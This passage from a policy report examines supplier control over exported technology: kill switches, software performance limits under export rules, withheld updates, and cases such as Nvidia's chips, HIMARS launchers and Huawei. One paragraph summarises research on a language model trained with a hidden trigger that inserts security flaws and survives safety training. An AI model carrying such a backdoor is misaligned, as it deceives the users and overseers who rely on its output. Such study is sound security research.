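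The slower method also has an advantage for a supplier that wants to put quiet pressure on a customer. *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that, according to American government auditors, only 25% of F-35s could perform all their missions in fiscal year 2025. Shortages of parts are a frequent cause. A partner whose deliveries slowed for political reasons might struggle to tell this from the usual delays.

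Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, accepted that the dependence was real but thought it was the wrong thing to worry about, because a European air force that relies on the United States for targeting, satellite communications and munitions could not fight a major war alone whichever aircraft it flew. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to replace the F-35 and change nothing else, but it makes the general problem look worse, since the dependence extends well beyond one aircraft.

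The scare has had modest effects on purchases so far. Portugal's defence minister said that the predictability of allies was "a factor to be reckoned with". Canada reviewed its order for 88 jets, but Fortune (2025) reports that Canadian defence officials strongly favoured buying them all. *Purchases of US-made fighter jets highlight Europe's defense autonomy dilemma* (2026) reports that several European countries were still taking delivery in September 2026, though its publisher, China Military Online, is a Chinese military outlet with an obvious interest in the subject. Buyers who fear supplier control may still accept it when the alternative is a worse aircraft.

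### A speed limit on a satellite link

In October 2026 Ukrainian forces found that terminals for Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite network, lost their connection above about 160 km/h. Ukraine was using the network for drones that chase Russian attack aircraft flying much faster than that. *Ukraine Just Exposed the Weakness in Canada's F-35 Gamble* (Kauffmann, 2026) describes Ukrainian officials negotiating with SpaceX and the Pentagon to get the capability back. The limit applied to a service the drones relied on, so it took effect without any change to the drones themselves.

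The buyer could not establish who had made the decision. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that such limits were up to the American military and ultimately the president. Trump denied ordering them. *The F-35's Software Dependencies* (Marinero, 2026) reports that Musk also said Ukraine had broken the terms of service. Such limits work badly even as leverage, because a customer that doesn't know who imposed a limit, or why, can't easily work out what would get it lifted.

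### American rules on Chinese cars

The United States makes the same argument when it is the buyer. In January 2025 BIS issued a rule against Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars, which exchange data with the outside world. The rule bans communications and automated-driving software from companies with sufficient ties to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027, and communications hardware from such companies, starting with model year 2030. Carmakers with such ties may not sell new connected cars in the United States even if they build them there.

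BIS feared that a foreign government could use the software to collect data on drivers and roads, or to take control of cars remotely. It was enough that the access existed and that China's government could compel companies under its jurisdiction to use it; BIS did not need to show that any company had done so. The Chinese regulator reasoned similarly about Nvidia. According to Asia Business Daily, the WeChat commentary on Nvidia also used cars as its example, warning that electric vehicles could suddenly stop on the motorway.

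The rule also addresses updates directly. It exempts software that existed before 17 March 2026, provided no company with the forbidden ties maintains or alters it after that date. An American carmaker can therefore keep old code from a Chinese supplier but can't accept that supplier's bug fixes, so it has to take over the maintenance or find another maintainer. This risks leaving some cars with software that nobody is well placed to repair.

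In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, tested an electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong inside a mountain, cut off from outside signals. It concluded that Yutong could reach the bus's battery and power controls over the mobile network to update software, and so could in theory stop the bus. Ruter reported no sign that Yutong had misused this access. The finding supports the buyers' view that supplier control is a backdoor, because the risk came from an ordinary maintenance feature.

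### How buyers protect themselves

Some buyers ask to read the source code. Britain took this approach with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone network equipment. From 2010, government-supervised experts examined Huawei's products at a centre in Banbury. In 2018 the centre's oversight board reported that the examiners could not confirm that the code they read was the code running in British networks, because compiling it didn't reliably produce the same program. Access to source code is therefore much more useful if the buyer can compile it and get exactly the file that the supplier delivered, which engineers call a reproducible build. The buyer also needs expert staff to repeat the check for each update.

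A stronger protection is the right to run one's own software. Israel is the only F-35 operator that has negotiated it, according to TWZ. Its jets can operate outside the American logistics network, carry Israeli software and get heavy maintenance at home, though Israel still needs spare parts from abroad. Britain asked for its own laboratory to reprogram mission data, and the United States finally refused in 2009. The right is evidently hard to get, even for a close ally. It also removes most of the supplier's leverage and lets the buyer rewrite performance limits, so a licensing office might approve fewer sales on these terms.

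Other buyers turn to domestic suppliers. China's Xiluodu dam stopped using Western industrial chips over security concerns in August 2025, according to a *South China Morning Post* headline listed by the Hoover Institution (2025). *Europe's push to reduce US reliance is reshaping the defense space market* (Ruitenberg, 2026) reports that American restrictions on satellite data have pushed European states towards their own systems. The EU also wants to rely less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for sensitive applications, but IO+'s *EU wants to exclude U.S. tech. Defense warns of risks* (2026) describes warnings from Europe's defence sector.

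A domestic supplier can still write bad code or lose its signing key, but the buyer's own courts and government have power over it. Most countries cannot become fully independent of foreign suppliers. The Swiss defence ministry said that doing so would require developing every system and component in Switzerland, which it considered neither realistic nor affordable.

Buyers of AI have a cheaper option in open-weight models. If the border guard runs such a model on its own computers, nobody can withdraw or change it without access to those computers. The weights could still contain hidden behaviour. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Nobody can find such a trigger by reading the weights, as one might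 find a suspicious line of source code. But a model on a computer with no outside connection cannot send pictures back to its supplier, which rules out the simplest form of spying.

### What engineers offer in reply

Engineers who favour supplier control usually propose designs that the buyer can inspect, rather than defending secret access. Under an auditable design, the supplier publishes how the update and licence checks work, lets outside experts examine them, and makes its builds reproducible. The supplier can also enter each release in a public log, so that it can't quietly send one customer a special version. These measures answer much of the complaint about verification for software, but less of it for hardware, because few buyers can confirm that the chip in their machine matches the published design.

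A second proposal is to require signatures from several parties. If the company and the border guard's own government must both sign an update, a thief needs both keys. If each key has a 2% chance of being stolen each year and the thefts are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.04%, or one in 2,500. The parties must also check the update's content before signing. In the SolarWinds case, a second signer who checked only that the file came from SolarWinds would have signed it too, but one who compiled the source code on a separate machine would have got a different file. The signers must also be independent of each other. Clipper split its keys between two agencies, but both belonged to the same government, which would do little to reassure a foreign buyer.

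The number of signatures required also affects who can withhold an update. If *t* of *n* parties must sign, then *t* dishonest parties can push through a harmful update, and *n* − *t* + 1 can block a useful one. If all three parties must sign, any one of them can block a bug fix or the renewal of an expiring licence. If any two of the three are enough, no single party can push through or block an update. The company, the buyer's government and a neutral body could share control this way. The supplier's own government would probably resist, because the buyer's government and the neutral body could then renew a licence that it wanted to end.

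A third proposal is buyer consent, meaning that no update runs until the owner approves it. Reber relied on this to distinguish a kill switch from optional features that the user controls, such as finding a lost phone. Consent stops a supplier from changing equipment without the owner's knowledge. It doesn't protect an owner who approves a compromised update, as SolarWinds' customers did, or stop a supplier from withholding updates.

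The table judges how far each measure meets the objections, assuming that the buyer has the staff to use it.

| Measure | Harmful or spying update from the supplier | Stolen signing key | Supplier withdraws support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-code access with reproducible builds | Largely met | Largely met, if the buyer checks every update | Not met, unless the buyer may also change the code |
| Right to run own software | Largely met | Met, if the supplier's key no longer works | Met for software, not for parts |
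| Domestic supplier | Met for foreign governments only | Not met | Largely met |
| Open-weight model on own computers | Partly met, as hidden triggers remain possible | Largely met | Met for the current version |
| Signatures from independent parties | Largely met, if they inspect the content | Largely met | Met for updates and renewals already written, if no one party can block them |
| Buyer consent | Partly met | Not met | Not met |

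Consent also means less when the buyer has little choice. In 2025 Nvidia said customers use monitoring software with their "knowledge and consent". The cloud companies that must now run its Fleet Intelligence software know about it and agree to it, so it is not a backdoor in the sense of the Clipper chip. But a cloud company in Malaysia that declines may find it harder to get its next chips, and it could reasonably feel that Nvidia had kept some control over the chips it had already sold.

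## Does a limit set in software hold?

A licensing officer can rate the border guard's speed-locked thermal camera by what its software allows or by what its hardware could do. Rating by software lets the company sell the camera to many more customers, but one who defeats the lock gets a fast camera that no official approved. Rating by hardware already accounts for the possibility that a customer will defeat the lock, but it gives the company less reason to fit one, and a customer who only wants the slow camera has to do the paperwork for the fast one.

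Whether export controls should take a software limit into account depends on how likely the limit is to hold. The people who write control lists have never adopted a general rule. They ignore software limits on a drone's range, accept them on a camera's frame rate, and accept them on encryption only if the lock is good enough.

### Range in the missile regime

The MTCR divides its list into two categories. Category I includes complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg at least 300 km. Members are supposed to apply a strong presumption of denial to these exports, according to an introduction to the regime on the Federation of American Scientists' website. Since 2020, however, the United States has treated many of the slower drones more leniently. Category II includes rockets and drones that can reach 300 km with a smaller payload, and governments have more freedom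 to approve those exports.

The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) defines range as the maximum distance a system can travel in stable flight. For a drone, officials assume a full tank, the most fuel-efficient speed and height, no wind and a one-way trip. They judge the system by the maximum capability its design allows and disregard "operational restrictions, limitations imposed by telemetry, data links or other external constraints".

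Suppose a company builds a drone that carries 500 kg of cargo and 200 kg of fuel, and burns half a kilogram of fuel per kilometre. Its software makes it land after 250 km. Its radio link fails beyond 150 km, and the brochure gives a working radius of 125 km to allow for the return flight. Under the annex, its range is the 400 km its fuel allows, which puts it in Category I. If officials used the software limit instead, the drone would fall short of 300 km and be in neither category.

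Most officials would probably ignore a software limit when assessing the drone's range. The annex tells them to disregard external constraints such as "operational restrictions", which is a natural description of a rule that makes a drone land early. A customer who removed the rule would have a 400 km drone without touching the airframe. The company's lawyers could argue that a stop in the drone's own flight software is internal, part of the design like the size of the fuel tank. With room for only 125 kg of fuel, the same drone would have an undisputed range of 250 km. The argument isn't hopeless, because the annex doesn't mention software limits by name.

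Governments also consider how far an operator can trade range for payload. Suppose another drone carries 450 kg for 400 km and burns fuel at the same rate. Its operator could replace 50 kg of fuel with cargo and still fly 300 km, which meets the Category I threshold exactly. Officials would presumably be no more persuaded by a software check that prevented takeoff with more than 450 kg of cargo than by the 250 km stop.

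The MTCR's method has an advantage for equipment that can change after sale. If a customer breaks the 250 km limit, or persuades the company to lift it, officials have already treated the drone as a 400 km drone. The method burdens companies with harmless reasons for a limit, such as a maker of cargo drones whose insurer won't cover flights over 250 km.

The method doesn't account for updates that improve a system's performance instead of unlocking performance it already had. A drone that carries 140 kg of fuel and burns 0.5 kg per km has a range of 280 km. If better engine software later cuts fuel consumption by a fifth, the range rises to 350 km, but the drone had no hidden 350 km range for officials to consider when they licensed it.

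Under the MTCR's rule on after-sales software, approval to export an item also authorises the minimum software needed for its safe operation "as originally intended", and bug fixes that don't otherwise enhance its capability or performance. This gives a baseline for telling a repair from an upgrade, which the Wassenaar note on software lacks. Neither the engine update nor a file that removed the 250 km stop would count as a bug fix, so neither would be automatically permitted, and the company would at least have to check both against the list.

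### Thermal cameras and the 9-hertz line

American rules on thermal cameras, by contrast, give weight to the limit. Frame rate matters because a slow camera loses track of moving objects. A lorry at 90 km/h travels almost three metres between frames at 9 hertz (nine frames a second), but only about 40 cm at 60 hertz. The slower camera works well for finding a leak in a roof but is much less useful for following the lorry.

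The American control list puts cameras that film at 9 hertz or less under a less restrictive entry. According to guidance from the Department of Energy, exporters can send them without a licence to every country except those Washington lists as supporters of terrorism. The department adds that many manufacturers offer the same model in fast and slow versions, which may therefore share much of their hardware.

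Officials saw fairly early that software could lift such a limit. A BIS rule in the Federal Register (2009) added an entry for software that could raise a camera's frame rate above 9 hertz, and required a licence to export it anywhere except Canada. BIS explained that the software could bring "previously exported cameras" up to the level of cameras that need a licence. This is unusually direct evidence for the view that existing rules already cover updates, because the drafters were thinking about equipment already abroad.

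The rule also removed the licence requirement for many faster cameras going to 36 friendly countries. They had to film at 60 hertz or less, have no more than 111,000 detector elements (a sensor of 384 by 288 has 110,592) and not be intended for building into another civil product. Apparently, a company could send such a 60-hertz camera to Germany without a licence but needed one for the software that would speed up a slow camera there. The reason may be that officials could count cameras and trusted the exporters' reports on them, while a program could be copied to any number of machines.

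BIS revised the software entry in 2012 while updating its list to match Wassenaar changes (Federal Register, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, 2012). The Wassenaar list has its own entry, 6D003.c in the EU and British numbering, for software that removes a frame-rate restriction from certain thermal cameras. This is the entry to check if the drone company sends the border guard a new version of the camera's program without the cap. It fits a short key less well, since a key isn't a program. American rules have a similar entry for high-speed cameras, a different kind that scientists use to film explosions. It covers software that can "enhance or release" their performance (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

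Even with the frame-rate limit, a seller needs a licence for a 9-hertz camera if it knows that a military end-user will get it, under a section of the American regulations in the eCFR. The 2009 rule defined that term broadly enough to include national police forces, so a border guard might well qualify. In February 2024 BIS dropped this requirement for some of America's closest allies. Officials therefore rely on the limit for ordinary customers, but also consider the buyer when it is a military end-user.

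The entries on frame-rate software don't cover a local engineer who removes the limit without exporting anything. The 9-hertz test also doesn't specify how hard the limit must be to remove. A maker could limit the camera to 9 hertz with a menu setting or a permanent change to the circuit, and either would meet the test.

### Encryption that stays off until someone supplies a key

The rules on encryption set a standard for software locks. In 2010 the Wassenaar states introduced "cryptographic activation". A manufacturer might build one model of router for the whole world, with strong encryption inside but switched off. The encryption entry covers the router only after the customer enters a key to turn the encryption on.

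The original wording didn't explicitly exclude certain arrangements that a manufacturer could use to get around the controls, a gap that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) calls a loophole. The Wassenaar states agreed on tighter wording in December 2014, and the United States adopted it on 21 May 2015.

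In the current American version, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cryptographic Activation*, the manufacturer must tie the activation mechanism to one device or one customer's devices. A digitally signed certificate would qualify, as would a licence key that depends on the device's serial number. If the mechanism isn't secure, the encryption entry covers a router from the day it leaves the factory, even if nobody has turned the encryption on. A later Wassenaar revision moved this release from control out of a note and into the main text of the entry. According to the Bureau, the move didn't change the release's scope.

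Export controls also apply to the means of activation. Under the American exception for encryption products, a company generally has to ask BIS for a formal classification before exporting activation items, and sometimes has to report twice a year or get a further licence, according to *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls, Reporting Requirements*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

This seems to be the best thought-out of these rules, because officials examine both the software limit and the means of removing it. The 2014 tightening is a reminder that manufacturers, as well as customers, can have an interest in a weak limit. A manufacturer that wants to sell routers in a difficult market may be happy to use one that everybody knows how to remove.

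Few buyers would go to much trouble to unlock strong encryption in a router, because anyone can download strong encryption software for free. So even if the encryption rule has worked quite well since 2015, that may be weak evidence about whether locks would hold on capabilities that buyers badly want.

### Nvidia's cap on mining

Nvidia's attempt to stop people from mining cryptocurrency on its graphics cards is a better test, because many owners wanted to break the limit. Miners earn coins by doing enormous numbers of calculations, and in early 2021 they were buying so many cards that gamers struggled to find any. Nvidia responded with a cap that cut the speed of a new card, the RTX 3060, by about half when it detected mining of Ethereum, then the most popular coin to mine on graphics cards. The company said the cap required the chip and its firmware as well as the driver, the software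 through which the computer runs the card.

The card went on sale on 25 February 2021. In mid-March, Nvidia admitted that it had mistakenly released a driver that lifted the cap on some cards. In May it began shipping several other models with a revised cap, under the label "Lite Hash Rate" (LHR). Miners recovered part of the lost speed during the summer. In May 2022, about a year after the revised cap was introduced, the mining company NiceHash announced that its software had restored full speed on most of the cards.

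Ethereum ended mining in September 2022, so Nvidia's cap on its graphics cards' mining speed did hold miners back for much of the time the company needed it to. A company that only wanted to steer cards towards gamers for a season or two might call that a modest success. It would not reassure an official who had approved the cards for export because of the cap, since the owners still had the cards after the cap stopped working.

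Nvidia held the keys throughout, and the first mining cap failed because of Nvidia's own error. A supplier has to protect its secret in every later release, and a popular product has many releases. The cap was also hard to design because it depended on what the owner was doing. A card that is slow at everything is simple to build, but this one had to detect mining and still run games at full speed. Proposals for chips that allow ordinary work but block certain kinds of AI work would face the same difficulty.

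### Slower links on chips for China

The first American rules on advanced AI chips, released on 7 October 2022, gave Nvidia a reason not to rely on software alone to limit its chips. They restricted exports to China of chips that met two thresholds, a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 and a rate of data exchange with other chips of 600 gigabytes a second. A chip met the second threshold even if it only could be programmed to reach that rate, so a software cap alone would not have been enough to avoid the restrictions.

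Nvidia's A100 chip met both tests. Within weeks the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, with a link speed of 400 gigabytes a second. An Nvidia spokesperson said that nobody could program the chip to exceed the American limit, according to Silicon UK's *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls*. The company said the hardware itself ensured this, according to AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*. Outsiders had little to go on besides Nvidia's word. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* guessed at an "LHR-like" lock, but LHR, Nvidia's earlier limit on cryptocurrency mining, had already been bypassed.

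In 2023 Nvidia also made a reduced version of its stronger H100 for China. This chip, the H800, exchanged data with other chips at about half the H100's speed, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China, called H800*. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent used it. Nvidia declined to give the exact differences between the two chips.

There is no well-known case of a customer restoring the full link speed on the A800 or H800, so as far as anyone has shown, the limit held. But it mattered less than officials had hoped, because link speed affects only the time chips spend exchanging data. Suppose a training run on A100s takes ten days, including two spent exchanging data. On A800s the exchanges take three days, so the whole run takes eleven. A customer can make up the difference with a few more chips or cleverer programming. In December 2024 the Chinese company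 DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, which was close to the best of its day, on 2,048 H800s.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had similarly concluded a year earlier that chips just under the thresholds could provide "nearly comparable" training capability, as quoted by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. On 17 October 2023 BIS removed link speed from the criteria. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect on 17 November, about a year after the A800 had gone on sale. BIS also presented the new entry as simpler to calculate, since companies had complained that few people could follow the old one.

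The new test added "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. A data-centre chip needed a regular licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. The density condition stops buyers from getting round the 4,800 limit by buying a larger number of small modern chips. Three chips with a TPP of 1,700 each have a total TPP of 5,100, but the old threshold would not have covered any of them.

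Administration officials said the density threshold would capture the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily. Dropping the link test would have been enough to catch the A800. HotHardware reported that its other specifications were virtually the same as the A100's, and the A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 4,992. DigiTimes's list of affected products also includes the L40 and the RTX 4090, a gaming card that Nvidia had not designed around the limit.

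The 2023 rule did not stop owners of A800s and H800s already in China from using them. CSET expected Chinese companies to rely on stocks of chips they had already imported.

The chip rules have always counted some limits, however. CSET notes that a finished chip may have a lower TPP than the same silicon had when it left the factory, because manufacturers often reduce performance during testing and packaging. This lets them sell a chip with a few faulty parts as a slower model. The rating applies to the finished chip, so a reduction that the manufacturer makes permanent before sale still counts. If a manufacturer mounts several weak chips on one circuit board, officials rate the board as a whole, which gives it a higher rating than any single chip on it.

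### Rocket launchers for Ukraine

Governments also limit weapons that they give away. In December 2022 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the United States had altered the HIMARS rocket launchers it was sending to Ukraine. These lorry-mounted launchers can fire several kinds of ammunition. The United States was supplying rockets with a range of about 80 km, but not the ATACMS missile, which has a range of up to 300 km. According to Task & Purpose's *US reportedly made sure HIMARS given to Ukraine couldn’t fire long-range missiles*, the alteration stopped the launchers from firing ATACMS.

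The limit that kept Ukraine's HIMARS launchers from firing long-range ATACMS missiles would have applied even if Ukraine had got the missiles from another country. The United States wanted to reduce the risk of a wider war with Russia, which had called long-range missiles a red line. By 23 November 2022 the United States had delivered or promised 38 launchers, according to The War Zone's *Ukrainian HIMARS Can’t Fire Long Range ATACMS Missiles*.

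It isn't clear what the Americans changed. TASS, the Russian state news agency, wrote that the report described changes to both hardware and software, and that the Pentagon, the White House and the Ukrainian armed forces had not commented. Gustav Gressel, an analyst at the European Council on Foreign Relations, told the German broadcaster DW that the United States could reverse the limitation.

The software limit on Ukraine's American launchers apparently held. In October 2023 the United States supplied ATACMS missiles and Ukraine fired them. Somebody had presumably lifted the restriction on some of the launchers by then, although Ukraine also had similar launchers from Britain and Germany. Ukraine doesn't seem to have lifted the restriction alone.

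The limit on Ukraine's launchers seems to have held for as long as the supplier wanted, but it was not tested hard. Ukraine had no ATACMS missiles before October 2023, so unlocking a launcher would have been of very little use. Tampering with one would also have risked the supply of ordinary rockets, which Ukraine needed every day and got from the same government.

A supplier can also limit a weapon by leaving parts out instead of locking its software, but that limit lasts only if the buyer can't get the parts elsewhere. DW reports that the M777 howitzers the United States began sending to Ukraine in April 2022 arrived without satellite navigation and its computers, partly because the Russians might capture and study one. The missing parts made the guns less accurate. The Ukrainians soon fitted their own systems, including a home-grown program for coordinating artillery fire. By May, according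 to press reports that DW cites, Ukraine was using guns with this program to stop a Russian river crossing.

### What makes a limit last

A limit should be more likely to hold when only the supplier has the key, when the limit is part of the hardware, and when few people have much to gain from breaking it. The cases only partly support this.

| Limit | Who could lift it | Where the limit was | Value of lifting it | Outcome |
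|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining cap, 2021–22 | Nvidia | Driver, firmware and chip | High for a great many owners | First version fell within weeks, the second within about a year |
| A800 and H800 links, 2022–23 | Nobody, according to Nvidia | Hardware, according to Nvidia | Moderate | Apparently held, but BIS stopped accepting it |
| HIMARS launchers, 2022–23 | The United States | Reportedly hardware and software | Low until Ukraine had the missiles | Apparently held until the United States changed its policy |
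| Howitzers, 2022 | Anyone with a substitute | Missing parts | High | Fell within weeks |

Control of the key is the weakest of the three predictors of whether a limit will hold. Nvidia controlled the key, and its first cap still failed. Control does make unlocking a policy decision, as it was with the launchers. This helps an official who trusts the supplier, but not one who suspects that the supplier would rather sell fast cameras than slow ones. The Wassenaar states evidently had such suppliers in mind when they rewrote the encryption rule.

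Hardware limits did better than software limits. The limit on the A800's link speed is the only one in the table that held against determined, well-funded customers without a shortage of ammunition to help it. It still failed in its purpose, because the customers worked around it. The howitzers also had a hardware limit, but it was very crude and lasted only a few weeks.

The value of breaking a limit seems to matter most, and simple arithmetic explains why. Let *n* be the number of devices that one successful break opens, *v* what the unlocked function is worth on each device, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *C* its cost. The attempt is worth making if

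*n* × *v* × *p* > *C*

The payoff from breaking the same lock depends on how many cameras the result can be used on. Suppose the fast version of the drone's camera costs €1,500 more than the slow one, and a skilled team would charge €200,000 for an attempt with a 50% chance of success. The border guard has 40 cameras, so it could expect to save €30,000 before paying the team, and it would do better to buy the keys. A dealer who could sell the result to the owners of 5,000 such cameras could expect €3.75 million.

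The encryption rule requires the manufacturer to tie each key to one device or one customer, to make stolen keys less useful. If a stolen key opens only one router, hardly any theft is worthwhile. This protection is partial, because someone who finds a flaw in the lock itself can open every router of that type. Nvidia's mining cap had the same weakness. Nvidia had sold the same few models to a vast number of people, each of whom lost money every day that the cap worked.

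The calculation also explains why a limit on a popular civilian product can fail sooner than one on a rare weapon, even if the weapon's limit is no better designed. But it poorly predicts what armies at war will do, because they don't value range or accuracy at market prices. A state can spend far more than €200,000 to remove a limit that keeps its weapons from reaching an enemy airfield. It can also keep trying for years, using laboratories that cryptocurrency miners don't have.

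On this evidence the MTCR is right to disregard software limits on range. A government can gain a great deal from an extra 150 km, and it already has an airframe that can fly that far. The lighter treatment of slow cameras seems reasonable for plumbers and surveyors but doubtful for an army, and the American rules divide them roughly this way. The border guard falls between the two. It would probably never break the lock for its own purposes, but if it lent its drones to an army, there would suddenly be much more to gain from breaking a lock that the company fitted for a customer with 40 cameras.

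The public record probably makes software limits on weapons look more durable than they are. Miners who broke the limit on graphics cards announced it because they wanted customers for their software. A government that removed a limit from a foreign weapon would keep it secret, especially from the supplier, whose spare parts it still needs. The absence of reported breaches is therefore much weaker evidence that a limit holds on a missile or radar than on a graphics card.

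## What has withholding updates achieved?

Refusing updates takes effect more slowly than locking a function, because the system keeps the abilities it had on delivery and loses value only as the things around it change. Suppliers or their governments have refused updates, or come close to it, in at least five prominent cases since 2019.

Withholding updates can make a system less capable and can change how the buyer behaves, and these two effects are easy to confuse. If the drone company cut off the border guard, the drones might get steadily worse at recognising vehicles while the border guard went on lending them to the army.

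### Huawei's phones and networks

Huawei is a Chinese company that makes phones and telephone network equipment. On 16 May 2019 BIS put it and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List, partly because American prosecutors had accused it of deceiving the authorities to evade American law. American companies then needed a licence to send Huawei almost anything, including patches, and BIS normally refused. As a result, Google could not freely send Huawei new software for phones that people already owned.

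Four days later the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a *Temporary General License* (2019) that allowed "software updates and patches" for networks already in operation, if Huawei had signed the contract for them by 16 May. The licence also covered phones already on sale by that date. An alert from the law firm Wiley, *Trump Administration Further Extends Huawei Temporary General License* (2019), explains that from August the updates could fix bugs and close security holes but could not add functions. American policy kept bug fixes separate from capability updates for a year. Huawei also had to certify that each transaction qualified.

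BIS kept extending the licence for a few weeks or months at a time. In March 2020 it asked the public whether to keep doing so and received 25 comments. All 13 companies and trade associations that replied supported the licence, while the 12 individuals and anonymous writers were hostile to it or to Huawei. One commenter warned that stopping security updates to millions of Huawei's customers would "create an enormous gap in security". Others pointed out that as many as a quarter of rural American phone companies used Huawei equipment. Congress had approved $1 billion to replace it, but the work was slow.

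The US Bureau of Industry and Security let the temporary general licence for exports to Huawei lapse on 13 August 2020. It kept only the provision on security research, according to its *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020). An American engineer could therefore still tell Huawei about a security flaw in a working network, but the engineer's company generally needed a licence to send the patch.

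Withholding updates directly hurt Huawei's customers. Engadget told owners of the P30 Pro, one of Huawei's best phones, that they probably wouldn't get the next version of Android. HotHardware's *Huawei's Temporary General License Expires Putting Future Android Phone Updates In Jeopardy* reported that the phones still worked, but their Google software would not be updated unless owners installed updates by hand, which Google advised against. Nation Thailand's *License allowing some trade with Huawei expires* (2020) reported that rural networks in the United States might have trouble too. The damage was smallest in China, Huawei's home market, because many phones sold there had never carried Google's services and Huawei could keep updating them.

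Huawei responded by replacing Android with its own operating system, HarmonyOS, which it unveiled in August 2019, while the temporary licence still had a year to run, and put on phones in 2021. The early versions could still run Android apps. HarmonyOS 5, released in October 2024, used none of Android's code, according to Xinhua's *Huawei's homegrown HarmonyOS tops 100 million devices* (2026). By 24 November 2026 more than 100 million phones, tablets and computers ran version 5 or later, and developers had produced more than 460,000 apps and services for them. TechNode's *HarmonyOS becomes the world’s third-largest mobile operating system, China’s MIIT says* (2026) reports that ranking from China's industry ministry. It is a distant third, since Android runs on billions of devices, and the figures come from Huawei and a government that wants it to succeed. But even if the figures are too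 high, Huawei now has a substitute for Android that it didn't have in 2019.

Getting there took more than five years and was expensive. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021 from a record 891 billion yuan the year before, according to the Deccan Herald. It has grown every year since, and 2025 was the second-best year in the company's history. Lost updates can explain only a little of the fall, and chip restrictions probably caused most of it. On 17 August 2020, four days after the licence lapsed, the Commerce Department (2020) made it much harder for Huawei to buy chips that foreign factories make with American technology. New Huawei phones had also lacked Google's apps since 2019, and Huawei sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor, in late 2020.

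It's hard to say that Huawei failed to change its conduct, because Washington never told it what conduct would bring the updates back. BIS described the temporary licence as time for customers to find other suppliers. BIS also reviewed applications with a presumption of denial, so Huawei had almost no chance of getting updates whatever it did. The deadline did put pressure on the rural phone companies, which was closer to what BIS wanted. But the United States also lost its influence over Huawei's phone software, because Huawei no longer uses Android and can't be threatened with losing it.

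### Chip-design software

In 2025 the United States briefly withheld electronic design automation (EDA) software from China. Engineers use it to lay out the billions of transistors on a chip and to check the design before a factory makes it. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens dominate the market, including in China.

BIS restricted Siemens's and Synopsys's Chinese business by private letter. Siemens's letter was dated 23 May. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May and suspended its financial forecasts the same day (Synopsys, 2025). It stopped sales, services and new orders in China and closed its support website to customers there, according to The Exchange Asia's *Synopsys Halts China Sales Amid New US Export Restrictions*, which relays a Reuters report on an internal letter. The block also applied to people working in China for global companies.

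On 2 July BIS withdrew the restrictions, and Synopsys began restoring access. A day later Hemmelgarn announced in *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (2025) that Siemens had restored full access and resumed support. The cut-off had lasted 40 days, counting from the Siemens letter.

Forty days is short compared with a chip project, which often takes a year or more. Customers generally rent EDA programs for a fixed term, so many could presumably keep using what they had installed. The tools become outdated mainly because each new manufacturing process comes with files that describe which shapes the factory can print, and the design programs have to handle them. A company designing simple chips for an old process could probably manage for years without updates, but one moving to the newest process would have trouble much sooner. Chinese suppliers such as Empyrean had good substitutes for only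 some of the tools.

The effect on policy is clearer than in Huawei's case. In April 2025 China had begun requiring export licences for several rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for cars and weapons, and shipments had slowed. American officials presented some of their May restrictions as a response. At talks in London in June, China agreed to approve more rare-earth exports and the United States agreed to remove its countermeasures. Withholding the software may well have helped American carmakers get their magnets, but China also regained the software for its chip designers by withholding magnets, so both governments ended up roughly where they had been.

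The episode made American software look unreliable to the Chinese designers. A company that had obeyed every condition lost access because of a dispute over metals, and regained it for reasons unrelated to its conduct. An engineer at such a company would reasonably conclude that keeping the terms gave little protection, and that a lower-quality Chinese tool might be worth having as a backup.

Washington has since renewed the threat. In October 2025, after China widened its rare-earth controls, President Trump announced controls on "any and all critical software" from 1 November, then dropped the plan after meeting Xi Jinping at the end of the month. The chip rule of November 2026 doesn't revive it. Neither the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of its changes includes a new limit on design software.

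The 2026 rule applies at a later stage, when the chip is manufactured. A factory making an advanced chip for an outside designer must presume that the chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise. BIS has removed some of the ways to show this when the designer comes from a country for which such chips need a licence. A Chinese company can therefore keep its American design software and still struggle to get its finished design made abroad.

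### Jamming pods for Ukraine's F-16s

A jamming pod is a container that hangs under a fighter jet, detects enemy radar and sends out signals to confuse it. It uses a stored library of radars and the best response to each. When the enemy changes its radar signals, someone has to measure the new ones, work out a response and update the library.

Denmark and the Netherlands gave Ukraine F-16s with older electronic warfare pods, and the first jets arrived in the summer of 2024. In late August the US Air Force announced that its specialists had reprogrammed the pods to counter Russian radars, using data from Denmark and Norway. The update gave the same aircraft better protection.

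During the American pause in aid and intelligence, which began on 3 March 2025, *Forbes* reported that support for the jamming pods on Ukraine's jets had ended too. The jets and pods kept working because the last threat library was still loaded. But Ukraine's pilots had lost access to the next one, and Russian crews could make the loaded library out of date by changing the software in many of their radars.

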